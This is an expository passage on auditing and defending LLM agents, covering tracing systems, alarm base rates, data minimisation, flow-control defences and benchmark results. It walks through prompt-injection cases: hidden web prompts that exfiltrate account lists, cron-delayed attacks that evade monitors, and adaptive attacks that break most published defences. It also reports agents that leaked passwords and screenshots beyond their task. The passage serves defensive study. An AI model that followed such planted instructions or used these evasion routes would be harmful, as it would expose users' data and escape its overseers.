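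It is hard to identify the cause of an agent's action from the outcome alone. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have asked for the deletion, or a poisoned document may have led the agent to it, and a system log looks the same in both cases. In the shop, a wrong refund could come from two customers with the same surname, a false claim in a ticket, or an instruction that an attacker planted in the agent's memory weeks earlier. Each cause needs a different repair, and without a record of the agent's steps the shop would have to guess which one to make.

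A record also reveals failures in which every action is allowed. In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran a research agent that called a search tool with the wrong arguments, received an error, and then kept making the same call. No permission rule would have blocked these calls, but the record clearly showed the repetition and the growing bill for model queries.

### What the agent program can record

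The easiest place to record a run is the agent program itself, which already handles every prompt and tool call. OpenTelemetry is a vendor-neutral open-source project for collecting telemetry. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of spans and their attributes, such as the model's name or the number of tokens, so a company can change its monitoring product without rewriting its agents.

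Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the span for a whole run has the name "invoke_agent" followed by the agent's name. A query to the model becomes "chat" plus the model's name, and a tool call becomes "execute_tool" plus the tool's name. The nine spans of the run on ticket 4417 now sit under a tenth for the whole run:

```
invoke_agent support-agent          14.2 s
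├─ chat model-a                      1.9 s
├─ execute_tool read_ticket          0.2 s
├─ chat model-a                      2.4 s
├─ execute_tool lookup_customer      0.1 s
├─ chat model-a                      2.8 s
├─ execute_tool issue_refund         0.9 s
├─ chat model-a                      2.7 s
├─ execute_tool send_email           0.6 s
└─ chat model-a                      2.6 s
```

If the hostile ticket had taken over this run, the tree would probably show a long series of customer lookups followed by an e-mail. An operator could spot that pattern without reading any text, but could not see who received the e-mail. OpenTelemetry marks the content of prompts and answers, including the arguments of tool calls, as "Opt-In", so a library records it only when the company asks for it. OpenTelemetry also warns that this content is likely to contain personal data. The shop could add its own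 attribute to record only whether the recipient matches the customer on the ticket. This would answer the main security question without storing the address or the text, which would create a privacy problem.

Many companies save storage by keeping only a sample of their traces. OpenTelemetry lists attributes that a program should set when a span begins, so that it can decide whether to keep the span before anyone knows whether the run will go wrong. A shop that keeps a random 1% of runs will lose the records of about 99% of attacks. It can avoid this by keeping every run that includes a refund or an e-mail and sampling the rest.

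The conventions still have the status "Development", which means that names can change, and they have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model provider. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Boyu Wang (2026) in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*. To avoid breaking existing systems, libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep sending the old format until a company switches to the new one, so both formats are in use.

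Software advertised as supporting the conventions often supports them only partly. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) reviewed the main libraries for Datadog, which sells monitoring software. Some replaced the standard names with their own. One sent numbers as text, and another attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own span. A wrong name causes no error message, and the dashboard shows zero. For security this is worse than a crash, because an alarm that counts "execute_tool issue_refund" spans will never go off if the library doesn't produce them. Groves advises inspecting the raw spans. The shop could also run a harmless weekly test that should set off the alarm.

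Spans show the order of an agent's steps but not what the model wrote before choosing them. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) adds this text by recording an agent on three "surfaces". The operational surface holds the agent program's method calls; the cognitive surface holds prompts, answers and any reasoning the model wrote out; and the contextual surface holds requests to databases, files and outside services. All records share one format, with a time, a trace number and a span number, so an investigator can match a refund to the reasoning that preceded it.

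AgentTrace is a Python package that wraps each public method of an agent to record the start of each call and its result or error. If the model's answer contains a marked reasoning passage, AgentTrace removes the passage and logs it separately. AlSayyad and colleagues say the package adds little overhead, but they report no measurements.

The logged reasoning is text that the model produced, not a record of the computation behind its choice, and a hostile ticket can influence it as much as the action. If an attacker poses as an auditor in the ticket, the model may write that the auditors need the records. An investigator can use this stated reason to find the passage that misled the model, but it doesn't prove why the model acted.

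### What the operating system can record

Application traces record only what the instrumented program does. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the trace includes the call to the command tool but not the files the script opens. This matters more for a programming agent, which runs commands often, than for the support agent, which has no command tool.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to start a process, open a file or make a connection. eBPF, a Linux technology, lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs to the points where the kernel handles these requests. Before loading such a program, the kernel checks that the program will finish and access memory safely. The agent needs no changes, and it cannot skip the recording unless it has gained control of the kernel.

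Kernel events show that a process opened a file but not why, so AgentSight also records the messages between the agent and the model. The agent encrypts its messages to the model provider, so AgentSight attaches to the encryption library's functions and copies each message before encryption or after decryption. It then uses three clues to link the model's answers to kernel events. The first is whether the agent's process or one of its descendants caused the event. The second is timing, since an event within 100 to 500 milliseconds of an answer probably resulted from it. The third is matching text, such as a file name that appears both in the answer and in the request to open the file.

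Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a programming agent that had to download and build a project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the system's list of user accounts to an outside server, disguised as a build step. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37. A second model analysed the merged events and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the task.

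These clues fail when an attacker waits. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that installs a malicious entry in cron, the Linux service that runs programs on a schedule. An hour later, cron starts the attacker's script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight does not link the script to the agent because cron is not a descendant of the agent and the delay is far longer than half a second.

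AgentLoupe gives each new prompt a number and uses it to label whatever the agent touches. When a labelled process writes a file, the file gets the label, and a process that later opens the file inherits it. In the cron test, the label passed from the agent to the script and from the script to the connection. AgentLoupe also traced an attack across two sessions, in which the agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file of standing instructions in the first session and followed it in the second. Labels that spread like this can end up on everything, a problem known in information-flow control as label explosion. AgentLoupe limits the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and storing only a link to the old one.

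Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, leave the model's messages out altogether and track only processes and files. Each has a marker τ, which is 1 if it has a causal link to the agent and 0 if not. When an event passes influence from a source to a target, Agent-Warden sets

τ(target) = τ(target) ∨ τ(source),

where ∨ means "or". A new process takes its parent's marker, a written file takes the writer's, and a reader takes the file's. When a process ends, its parent takes its marker too, in case the parent used the result. This errs on the side of caution and will sometimes link events that had nothing to do with each other.

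| System | How it links an action to the agent | Slowdown measured by its developers | Staged attacks or chains tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Ancestry, timing, matching text | 0.4% to 4.9% | One injection attack |
| AgentLoupe | Prompt labels on processes, files and connections | 4.5% to 8.0% | Two delayed attacks |
| Agent-Warden | Markers on processes and files | 0.2% to 3.5% | One chain, 120 runs |

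The slowdown is small enough for most uses. Bao and colleagues also ran AgentSight on their own machine and measured a slowdown of 1.7% to 4.5%, so tracking delayed effects adds a few more percentage points. Accuracy is less well established. Agent-Warden reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs, but its developers had written the test to produce that chain. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often their labels are wrong, and neither of the other papers gives an error rate for ordinary work.

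Each system also has gaps. Agent-Warden doesn't record network connections, pipes between processes or files that a program maps directly into memory, and its file markers disappear when the computer restarts. Kernel recording is of little use against a tool server that misuses a permitted channel. In the postmark-mcp case, it would have shown only a normal connection to the mail service. It would have revealed much more about the stealer in Microsoft's Agent Framework, which read password files and contacted an unfamiliar address.

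### Recording whose authority the agent used

The shop's refunds go through a payment company and its e-mails through a mail service, and each keeps its own logs in its own format. Suppose Ana asks the agent to deal with ticket 4417 while Ben asks it for a report on last month's refunds. The agent passes some of the work to helper agents, which start their own traces. Afterwards the logs contain ten tool calls by the same service account. To find out which calls came from Ana's request, an investigator would have to compare timestamps and guess.

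Mishra and Sharad, who work at the log-analysis company Splunk, prove that guessing is unavoidable here. They call each grant of authority from a person or service to an agent a delegation. If the logs contain the events, their attributes and their causal links, but nothing that depends on which delegation each event belongs to, then two different assignments of events to delegations can produce exactly the same logs. For ten calls and two delegations, 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 assignments give each delegation at least one call, and all of them are consistent with the logs. The result follows almost directly from its assumption, since a fact omitted from the logs cannot be recovered from them. It is still useful because companies often hope that a trace number will identify the delegation, when it records only which step caused which, not who authorised them.

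The proposed solution is a gateway between the agents and the tools. When Ana makes her request, the gateway creates a delegation number and ties it to her authenticated identity. It adds the number to every tool call made for that request. If the agent passes work to a helper, the helper gets a new number linked to Ana's. The gateway also translates each tool's operations into a few common verbs (read, write, share and invoke). It marks calls without a delegation as unbound, so that nobody mistakes missing data for a call without an owner. An investigator can then use a single query to list every record that Ana's request touched.

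In a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, Mishra and Sharad tested three workflows. In two of them, a typical delegation was split into 35 and 55 causally unconnected pieces, respectively, so grouping calls by trace would not have kept it together. In the third, each delegation formed a single trace. The gateway's numbers identify the delegation of every call that passes through it, but this follows from the design, not the experiment. The simulation was set to send only 80% of calls through the gateway. In a small test with real tool calls, the gateway added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls.

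A delegation record shows whose authority the agent used, but not whether that person wanted the action. If the hostile ticket takes over Ana's run, the e-mail to the attacker is recorded under Ana's name. A company that uses these records to assign blame could easily accuse the wrong person.

### Turning records into alarms

Nobody can read every trace, so a program has to pick out the suspicious ones. One simple method compares what the agent planned with what it did. Toruk (2026) does this in *BekchiAI*, a platform for monitoring agents. Let *P* be the set of tools in the agent's plan and *A* the set of tools it called. Then

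unplanned = *A* \ *P* and missing = *P* \ *A*,

where the backslash means "in the first set but not the second". If the support agent plans to use its four tools and the trace also contains a call to a tool that deletes records, the unplanned set contains that tool and the platform can raise an alarm.

The method misses the shop's main threat. In the hostile run, the agent reads the ticket, looks up customers and sends an e-mail, all with tools from the plan, so the unplanned set is empty. The missing set contains the refund tool, but it also does whenever an honest customer is not owed a refund. The sets don't record how often the agent called a tool or with what arguments, which are the details that reveal the attack. Toruk reports no error rate for the check.

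Sequence rules use more of the record. The shop could raise an alarm whenever one delegation reads several customers' records and then shares something externally. Mishra and Sharad propose a more general rule, which records the combinations of tool, action, data type and sensitivity that a delegation normally uses and raises an alarm at a new combination with serious consequences if nobody has approved a wider task. In their example, an agent that should summarise quarterly sales opens a table of employees' pay and posts a breakdown to a large chat channel. Their sketch learns what is normal from the early part of the same delegation. The support agent reads the hostile ticket in its first step, so the shop should take its baseline from earlier tickets instead.

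A graph is more useful for an investigation than a list of events. Li and colleagues build a provenance graph that connects an agent's tools, models and memory to its goals, reasoning and actions, and audit it in four steps. The auditor first picks a suspicious point, such as the e-mail to an outsider, and then traces backward to the ticket that prompted it. Next, the auditor traces forward from the ticket to see whether it also left an instruction in the memory or reached another agent. Finally, the auditor checks the properties of the path, such as whether the source was trusted and whether a person confirmed the action.

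Li and colleagues tried this on four composite attacks in OpenClaw, an agent runtime, and reconstructed all four. They also rated their graph against nine other kinds of record, from software inventories to traces, and only the graph got full marks on all six audit questions. Both results depend on the attacks and criteria they chose. The graph also can't show anything missing from the records used to build it.

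AgentSight and AgentLoupe use language models to check whether a trace makes sense. A model can flag that sending a password file has nothing to do with building a program, even if nobody wrote a rule about it. AgentLoupe's reviewer rated the cron attack at the highest threat level with a confidence of 0.95. The model produced this score itself, and it does not mean that 95% of such alarms are correct. The reviewer is open to prompt injection, like any filter built on a language model, because the trace contains the attacker's text.

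### Ten hostile calls in a million

Even a good detector performs poorly when attacks are rare. Suppose a large company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them hostile, and a detector catches 83% of the hostile calls but wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest. These figures are assumptions, but many teams would be pleased with a detector this accurate.

It finds 0.83 × 10 = 8.3 hostile calls a day. It also flags 0.004 × 999,990, or about 4,000, honest ones. The probability that a flagged call is hostile is

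8.3 / (8.3 + 4,000) ≈ 0.2%,

or about one in 480. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alarm, a day's alarms take 334 hours, the work of about 42 people. In practice the company would have fewer reviewers, who would soon learn that nearly every alarm is false and stop looking closely.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even if it caught all ten hostile calls, reviewers would still face about 4,000 false alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one legitimate call in 120,000, compared with one in 250 now. A team would also find it difficult to show that a detector meets this rate, because they would have to run it on several hundred thousand calls they know to be legitimate.

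### Getting fewer and better alarms

The company can start by reviewing only calls that could do serious harm. Suppose 2% of the calls move money or send data outside the company, and all ten hostile calls are among them. At the same error rates, the detector now raises about 80 false alarms and the same eight true ones, so roughly one alarm in eleven is real. One or two people can review that many in a day. But nobody reviews the other calls, and an attacker may use one of them to prepare an attack, for example by writing an instruction into the agent's memory.

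Combining different signals reduces the number of false alarms further. Suppose a second check catches 80% of hostile calls and flags 1% of honest ones, and the company reviews only calls that both checks flag. If the checks' errors are independent, fewer than one false alarm a day remains, and the company still catches 6.6 of the ten hostile calls. But errors are often related. For example, both checks might flag a mailing to every customer with a late parcel. If the second check also flags half of the honest calls that the first one flagged, 40 false alarms remain. Two models that read the same ticket are especially likely to make related errors, so a model works better alongside a check that doesn't use the text, such as comparing the recipient with the customer's address in the database.

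If that comparison is reliable, the shop can refuse the e-mail before the mail service sends it, as the reference monitors in CaMeL and Progent do, and doesn't need an alarm. An alarm may arrive too late to prevent anything. AgentSight's model, for example, reviews traces in the background while the agent continues to work. Toruk's platform lets an operator stop an agent remotely, but the agent has to fetch new commands from the platform and carry them out, so the stop fails if the agent cannot reach the platform.

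Blocking makes sense only with an accurate rule, since blocking every call the detector flags would stop about 4,000 legitimate calls a day. Monitoring is therefore most useful for actions that no simple rule can judge, such as an eight-dollar refund that may not be due, and it works best when the shop can still reverse them. The shop could have the payment company hold each refund until the evening, giving a reviewer the afternoon to check the most suspicious ones, but it cannot hold an e-mail that a customer is waiting for.

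## Limiting the data that agents and their records hold

The shop cannot recall an e-mail once the agent has sent it, but it can limit what data the e-mail could contain. Privacy specialists therefore put most emphasis on minimisation, which means giving the agent and its records only the data the work requires. Data that never enters the context, memory or logs cannot leak from them, even if an attack goes unnoticed.

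If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of attempts and each success exposes *r* customer records, an attempt exposes *p* × *r* records on average. Training and filters lower *p*, but a team can only estimate *p* by testing, and only for the attacks it tries. Limiting the data the agent can reach lowers *r*, which an engineer can read off the agent's database permissions. If the shop has 50,000 customers and replaces a key to the whole table with a key to one record, a single run can expose at most one record instead of 50,000, even in an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

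### Where one customer record goes

Suppose the lookup tool returns everything the shop holds on Maria, the customer who filed ticket 4417: her name, e-mail address, home address, telephone number and past orders. The result arrives after the second of the run's five queries to the model, so the program sends her record to the model provider with each of the three remaining queries. The trace can also hold copies, because OpenTelemetry has an optional field for the chat history given to the model. A company that turns this field on stores the history again with every query. If it also records tool results, Maria's record appears in at least four spans: the lookup and the three queries after it.

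| Copy | Who can read it | How long it lasts | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The model and the agent program | Until the run ends, or longer if the program saves sessions | Any tool that sends data out |
| Model provider | The provider's systems, and its staff where the contract allows | From no storage to the period in the contract | A breach, or a stolen account key |
| Tool arguments | Whoever runs each tool server | As long as that server keeps its logs | A malicious server, such as postmark-mcp |
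| Memory | Every later run that loads it | Until someone deletes it | A reply to a different customer |
| Trace store | Engineers, and often a monitoring vendor | The store's retention period | Overly broad access, or a breach |
| Evaluation dataset | Every developer who runs the tests | Often indefinitely | A copy on a laptop or in a public repository |

Evaluation datasets are easy to overlook when deleting personal data. Teams often build realistic tests from old traces and keep the tests unchanged to compare versions of the agent. A customer's record can therefore remain in a test after the original trace is deleted. If a customer asks a company to delete her data and the company clears only the customer table, any copies in traces and tests remain.

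Agents also copy data in ways their designers didn't plan. The security vendor Glow found more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 organisations in public GitHub repositories. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* explains that developers had asked their agents to show what a visual change looked like before and after. GitHub's website lets people attach images to a private project, but the agents were working from the command line, which didn't, so they uploaded the screenshots to public repositories and linked to them.

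One set of leaked screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. They would have been harmless if the agent had used test data with invented customers. The manufacturer whose employee ran the agent had not noticed the leak, because the agent worked on the employee's laptop and used a personal GitHub account. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, 93% of the cases involved repositories under a developer's own username, which a company would miss if it monitored only its own GitHub account.

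### Fetching only the fields a task needs

The agent needs only the shipping fee and e-mail address from Maria's record to settle ticket 4417, so the lookup tool can return just those two fields. The shop can go further by having the e-mail tool accept a ticket number and look up the address itself. The address then never enters the agent's context, and a hostile ticket cannot change the recipient.

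Fu, a researcher quoted by LeadDev, argues for filtering data by the user's role before it reaches the prompt. He thinks models may recognise broad organisational boundaries but have difficulty determining which details each role can see. With a filter in the lookup tool, engineers can define those permissions once, in code they can test.

It is hard to predict which fields a task will need. If Maria writes that the courier used her old address, the agent has to see the address on file. The shop could offer a second tool that returns one further field at a time, but each field would then require another tool call. Field selection also doesn't filter the complaint itself, in which a customer may mention an illness or paste a card number.

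### Replacing names with reversible tokens

For text that the model must read, the program can replace each identifier with a token and keep the real value in a table outside the context:

```
Complaint:      Maria Lopez (maria@example.com) says her parcel was late
Sent to model:  PERSON_1 (EMAIL_1) says her parcel was late
Model's call:   send_email(to=EMAIL_1, body="Dear PERSON_1, ...")
Executed call:  send_email(to="maria@example.com", body="Dear Maria Lopez, ...")
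```

The provider never receives the name. If the program writes traces before it restores the real values, the trace store and any tests built from it also hold only tokens. The tokens should be random. A hash, which is a fixed scrambling of the value, protects short identifiers much less well. There are only 10¹⁰ ten-digit telephone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second can recover any of them from its hash within ten seconds.

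Tokens do not prevent malicious instructions in a ticket from causing the model to misuse a tool. If the model follows an instruction to send PERSON_1's details to an outsider, the program will restore the real details before sending them unless it first checks that the destination is allowed. The table of real values is also a target for attackers, so the program should delete it when the run ends.

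The program must find identifiers before it can replace them, and small error rates add up. If a recogniser catches 95% of identifiers and each conversation contains ten, it will miss at least one in about 40% of conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming independent errors. Even if every identifier is replaced, the remaining details may identify a person. For example, a complaint might mention late flowers for a well-known local wedding.

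Replacement can also remove information the task requires. A model that receives only EMAIL_1 cannot detect a typing error in the e-mail address. If the complaint says "Ms Lopez" and the record says "Maria Lopez", the program has to decide whether to give both the same token. A mistake could send the refund to the wrong customer.

### Keeping passwords out of the context

Access to passwords and keys can be restricted more strictly than access to other data, because the model almost never needs to read them. To request a refund in the shop, the model should supply only an order number and an amount. The payment server then adds its key from its own secure store and contacts the bank. The key never appears in a prompt, so the model cannot repeat it and the prompt logs cannot contain it.

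An agent that can read stored passwords can leak them without any attacker being involved, simply by reading them while looking for something else. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case that the security vendor NordLayer published in November 2026. During a routine code review, a coding agent could not find a configuration file, so it read all of the computer's variables, where developers often keep passwords. Over ten sessions, the agent repeatedly read entire configuration files and leaked live production passwords and access tokens for a personnel system. It did so again despite earlier warnings. NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories, and one case cannot show how common they are.

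File permissions stay in force across sessions, but a warning typed in one session may be missing from the next. The reliable way to protect production passwords is to keep them off any machine where the agent can run commands. Storing credentials in a tool gives little protection if the agent can open the tool's configuration file. The tool can also leak them through an error message that quotes the full connection details, so it should return only a short error code.

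Agents can write secrets into files as well as read them. For example, when Claude Code asks to run a command and the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that the security vendor Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of this file on GitHub, containing 2,539 secrets. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that the file does not belong in a repository and that developers had added it by hand, according to the Russian-language article *Claude Code помог опубликовать тысячи паролей и ключей доступа на GitHub* (2026). But Cybernews reports that Claude co-authored the commit containing the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories.

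Deleting a key after it leaks may be too late. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes an attacker's agent that began pulling data from a victim's cloud store five minutes after it started searching GitHub.

### Redacting traces and storing their text separately

Redaction removes private text from telemetry before anyone stores it. The shop can redact in the agent program or in a collector, a service that receives spans and forwards them to the trace store. Redacting in the agent program is safer because the private text then never leaves the program as telemetry.

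Many redaction tools look for patterns, such as the shape of a card number. Apiiro's findings show that secret scanners, which search for known prefixes and long random strings, mostly miss a password that a developer types after a database command, because it looks like an ordinary word. An approved list of fields works better for traces. The program keeps only the listed fields, such as the tool, duration and result code, so it also drops any fields that a later version of a library adds.

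Investigators sometimes need the full text, however, to find the sentence that misled the model. The shop can store that text encrypted in a second store and leave only a reference in the span. Engineers who track slow queries would use the spans, while only two or three investigators could open the text, and the second store would log each access. The two stores can be linked by a conversation identifier, which OpenTelemetry's conventions already tell programs to record when they have one.

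The stores can then have different lifetimes, within legal limits. If the shop keeps text for 14 days and spans for a year, a breach exposes two weeks of complaints. But if an instruction that an attacker planted in the memory takes effect after a month, the spans will show which run wrote to the memory, while the ticket that caused it will have expired. Keeping the text longer for runs that write to memory or raise an alarm would close most of this gap. The spans are also still personal data if they show that Maria contacted the shop three times in a week.

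### Giving each customer a separate memory

A support agent that remembers Maria's preference for card refunds can serve her better next time. If all runs share one memory, that note may turn up when the agent answers another customer. The program should store each note under the customer's account number and load only the notes for the account on the current ticket. The account number has to come from the customer's login, because if the model chose it, text in a ticket could lead the model to load someone else's notes.

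Each customer needs a separate agent memory, because Ana, the staff member, handles hundreds of customers and a single memory for all her work would mix their data. Separate memories also limit an attacker, since an instruction planted through one customer's ticket can affect only later runs for that customer.

The drawback of keeping a separate memory for each customer is that the agent cannot use what it learns from one customer's case to help another. Some lessons, such as a courier's repeated delays in one town, contain no personal data and would help other customers. An employee could review such notes and move them to a shared memory, but a note about a town with only one customer still describes that customer.

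### FLOWSEAL: checking what leaves the agent

Some agents must hold private data and deal with outsiders in the same run. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied personal assistants in this position. One existing defence instructs the model to follow fixed steps when it receives a request for information: check who is asking, ask the data's owner for consent and wait for the answer. These steps begin only if the model recognises the request, so Shim and colleagues designed three attacks that do not look like one:

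- The attacker asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.
- The attacker lists true and invented facts about a person and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The facts that remain are true. In the shop, a stranger could list five home addresses for Maria and ask the agent to strike out the outdated ones.
- An e-mail tells the agent to reply only "completed", while a shared page asks it to write down the details.

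Their defence, FLOWSEAL, applies information-flow control to privacy. Before the agent starts, the company registers each sensitive record and its owner. A program detects when a tool result contains one of these records, and from then on it intercepts every call that would write or share something. It allows messages to recipients the owner has approved and blocks messages to known bad recipients. For any other recipient, it sends only the protected records and the proposed text to a checker, a separate model call that returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". After a block, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

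Shim and colleagues ran each of 105 scenarios three times. The leak figures below are the share of sensitive items that reached the attacker. The output filter is a model that checks outgoing text without tracking where the text came from.

| Measure | Consent steps in the prompt | Output filter | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked through a shared document | 52.2% | 62.2% | 0.5% |
| Leaked through deletions | 75.6% | 54.2% | 2.3% |
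| Leaked through split channels | 43.8% | 63.9% | 2.2% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 44.7% | 25.1% | 72.4% |
| Items shared when the owner would consent | 66.6% | 85.6% | 32.7% |

The output filter let most of the private items through and left three-quarters of the harmless tasks unfinished. FLOWSEAL did far better on both measures, but the harmless tasks required no private data. When sharing was the right outcome, FLOWSEAL shared only about a third of the items, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often. This would matter less for the shop than for a personal assistant, since Maria owns her record and messages to her need no check.

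FLOWSEAL also depends heavily on its checker. When Shim and colleagues replaced the checker with a rule that blocked all unknown recipients, the agent completed no harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed them all, 24.9% of the items leaked through the shared-document attack. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and it sometimes blocks text that only mentions a record. Shim and colleagues did not test prompt injection, so these figures do not show how the checker would handle a proposed message containing instructions addressed to it.

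In a smaller test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked 34.7% of the items under a defence that only advises the agent, and none under FLOWSEAL. Only facts repeated word for word counted as leaks, so the test would have missed the paraphrases that FLOWSEAL handles worst. In the main simulation, FLOWSEAL raised the cost of a run from 9.2 to 10.9 cents and the delay by 37%.

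### Rules inside the database

An agent that writes its own database queries can combine records in ways that no list of fields can cover. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2026) proposes that the database check how each result was produced. Unlike ordinary access control, which determines who may read a table, the proposed rules determine which records may contribute to a result and in what combination.

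Suppose the shop's agent may report average delays by town, but no average may rest on fewer than three customers. In the notation of Summers (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, the rule would look roughly like this:

```
SOURCE customers
CONSTRAINT count(distinct customers.id) >= 3
ON FAIL REMOVE
```

A program called Passant rewrites each query before the database runs it, so that the query also counts the customers behind each average and drops towns with fewer than three. Another rule could keep a customer's records out of the results for an agent serving someone else. The database enforces both rules regardless of what text led the agent to write the query.

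Speed was the main obstacle, because making a database record which rows produced each result added 2,000% to 75,000% to the running time of some standard test queries. Passant computes only what the rule needs, and its average overhead on five database systems was about zero. These tests measured speed with a rule that removed no rows, so they do not show how many leaks the rules would prevent.

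Passant checks one query at a time, which leaves a familiar gap in statistics. Suppose ten customers in a town waited an average of 3 extra days, and the nine who ordered before June waited an average of 2⅓. Both averages satisfy the rule, but together they reveal the tenth customer's delay:

10 × 3 − 9 × 2⅓ = 9 days.

If Maria is the only one who ordered later, the agent has disclosed her record. Summers leaves rules across several queries to future work.

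*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from queries to an agent's tool calls and replies by treating each one as a new row in a table. In one example, a user asks for Joyce's health records, but the agent cannot find them and returns Jake's. A rule blocks a reply that contains a patient's social security number unless the user named that patient. On AgentLeak, a test of information leaks, such rules cut the leak rate by an average of 66.9 percentage points across five models. However, the example rule matches only the exact number, so a reply that spaced the digits differently would pass.

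AgentLeak does not measure task completion, so it cannot show how the rules affect it. A second test, with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks under attack, gives some indication. Ending the run at the first violation lowered the share of completed tasks by 36.2 percentage points, and returning a general warning lowered it by 10.5. When the program named the broken rule and the records the agent could use, the share was 6.5 points higher than for an agent with no defence. A language model wrote most of these rules from a few examples that people had corrected, and in another test they were strict enough to block legitimate actions for one model.

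## Do the defences hold, and what do they cost?

Defences keep blocking some tasks and adding queries to the model even if a serious attack never comes. Whether a company needs fixed rules outside the model therefore depends on how often attacks get past a well-trained model and how much legitimate work the rules prevent. Researchers have measured both, but their results vary greatly with the attackers and tasks they choose.

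### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Many of the published figures come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark whose lead author, Edoardo Debenedetti, also led the work on CaMeL. It combines 97 ordinary tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel service and team chat with planted instructions to make 629 security cases. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to summarise unread e-mails, and one of them contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to an outside server.

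*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary program code, rather than a language model, determines the result of each run by checking whether the simulated e-mail went out or the money moved. Researchers usually report the attack success rate alongside the share of user tasks the agent completes with and without an attack.

Small design choices affect these figures. Shi, He and colleagues, who developed Progent, found that one test counted an attack as successful if the agent requested the forbidden tool call, even if a policy blocked it, so they corrected those results by hand. They also left out two tests in which the planted text only recommends a different hotel, because even a person could not tell such a recommendation from an honest one. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it means Progent's figures do not cover false information,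 such as a customer's false claim that a parcel arrived late.

A greater weakness is that the attacks, which *AgentDojo* itself calls "relatively simple", are fixed and public. Anyone designing a defence can study them first, and a laboratory can train its model on them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers probably trained the GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on the most widely used attack, which presents the planted instruction as important. A model that has learned to distrust that wording will score well even if it has learned nothing more general.

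*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) shows on a small scale that attacks succeed more often when they are optimised for the setup they target. On 16 AgentDojo cases with a small open model, ordinary attack texts succeeded once against an undefended agent and never against one with a detector. Texts optimised for each setup succeeded in nine cases without the detector and five with it.

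### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences this way. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that invest most heavily in model-side defence.

Like OpenAI's automated attacker, their programs repeatedly revise a hostile text based on the results of earlier attempts. One program calculates useful changes from the model's internal values, another trains a language model to write attacks, and a third combines and varies the most successful texts. For each defence, the team chose the automated method it expected to work best and did not limit the attacker's computing power. More than 500 people also attacked the defences by hand in a public competition run by the team.

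| Kind of defence | Defence | Success under an adaptive automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Prompting | RPO, an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
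| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Filter | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden test | MELON | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to obtain harmful content, while the other ten defences guard against prompt injection. The hidden tests rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON's design, so secrecy gave limited protection.

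The defences had looked much stronger against fixed attacks. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences. Many of the texts that worked presented the attacker's action as a routine step that the user's task required, which also explains why repeating the user's request gave so little protection. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

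These percentages give the share of test cases in which a long search eventually found a working text, so they do not mean that nine out of ten hostile tickets would work. Against the filters, the search program also used the detector's confidence score, which the shop would never show a customer. The tests of different defences used different benchmarks, so the table is not a ranking. Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as the use of delimiters, the version that its inventors advise against.

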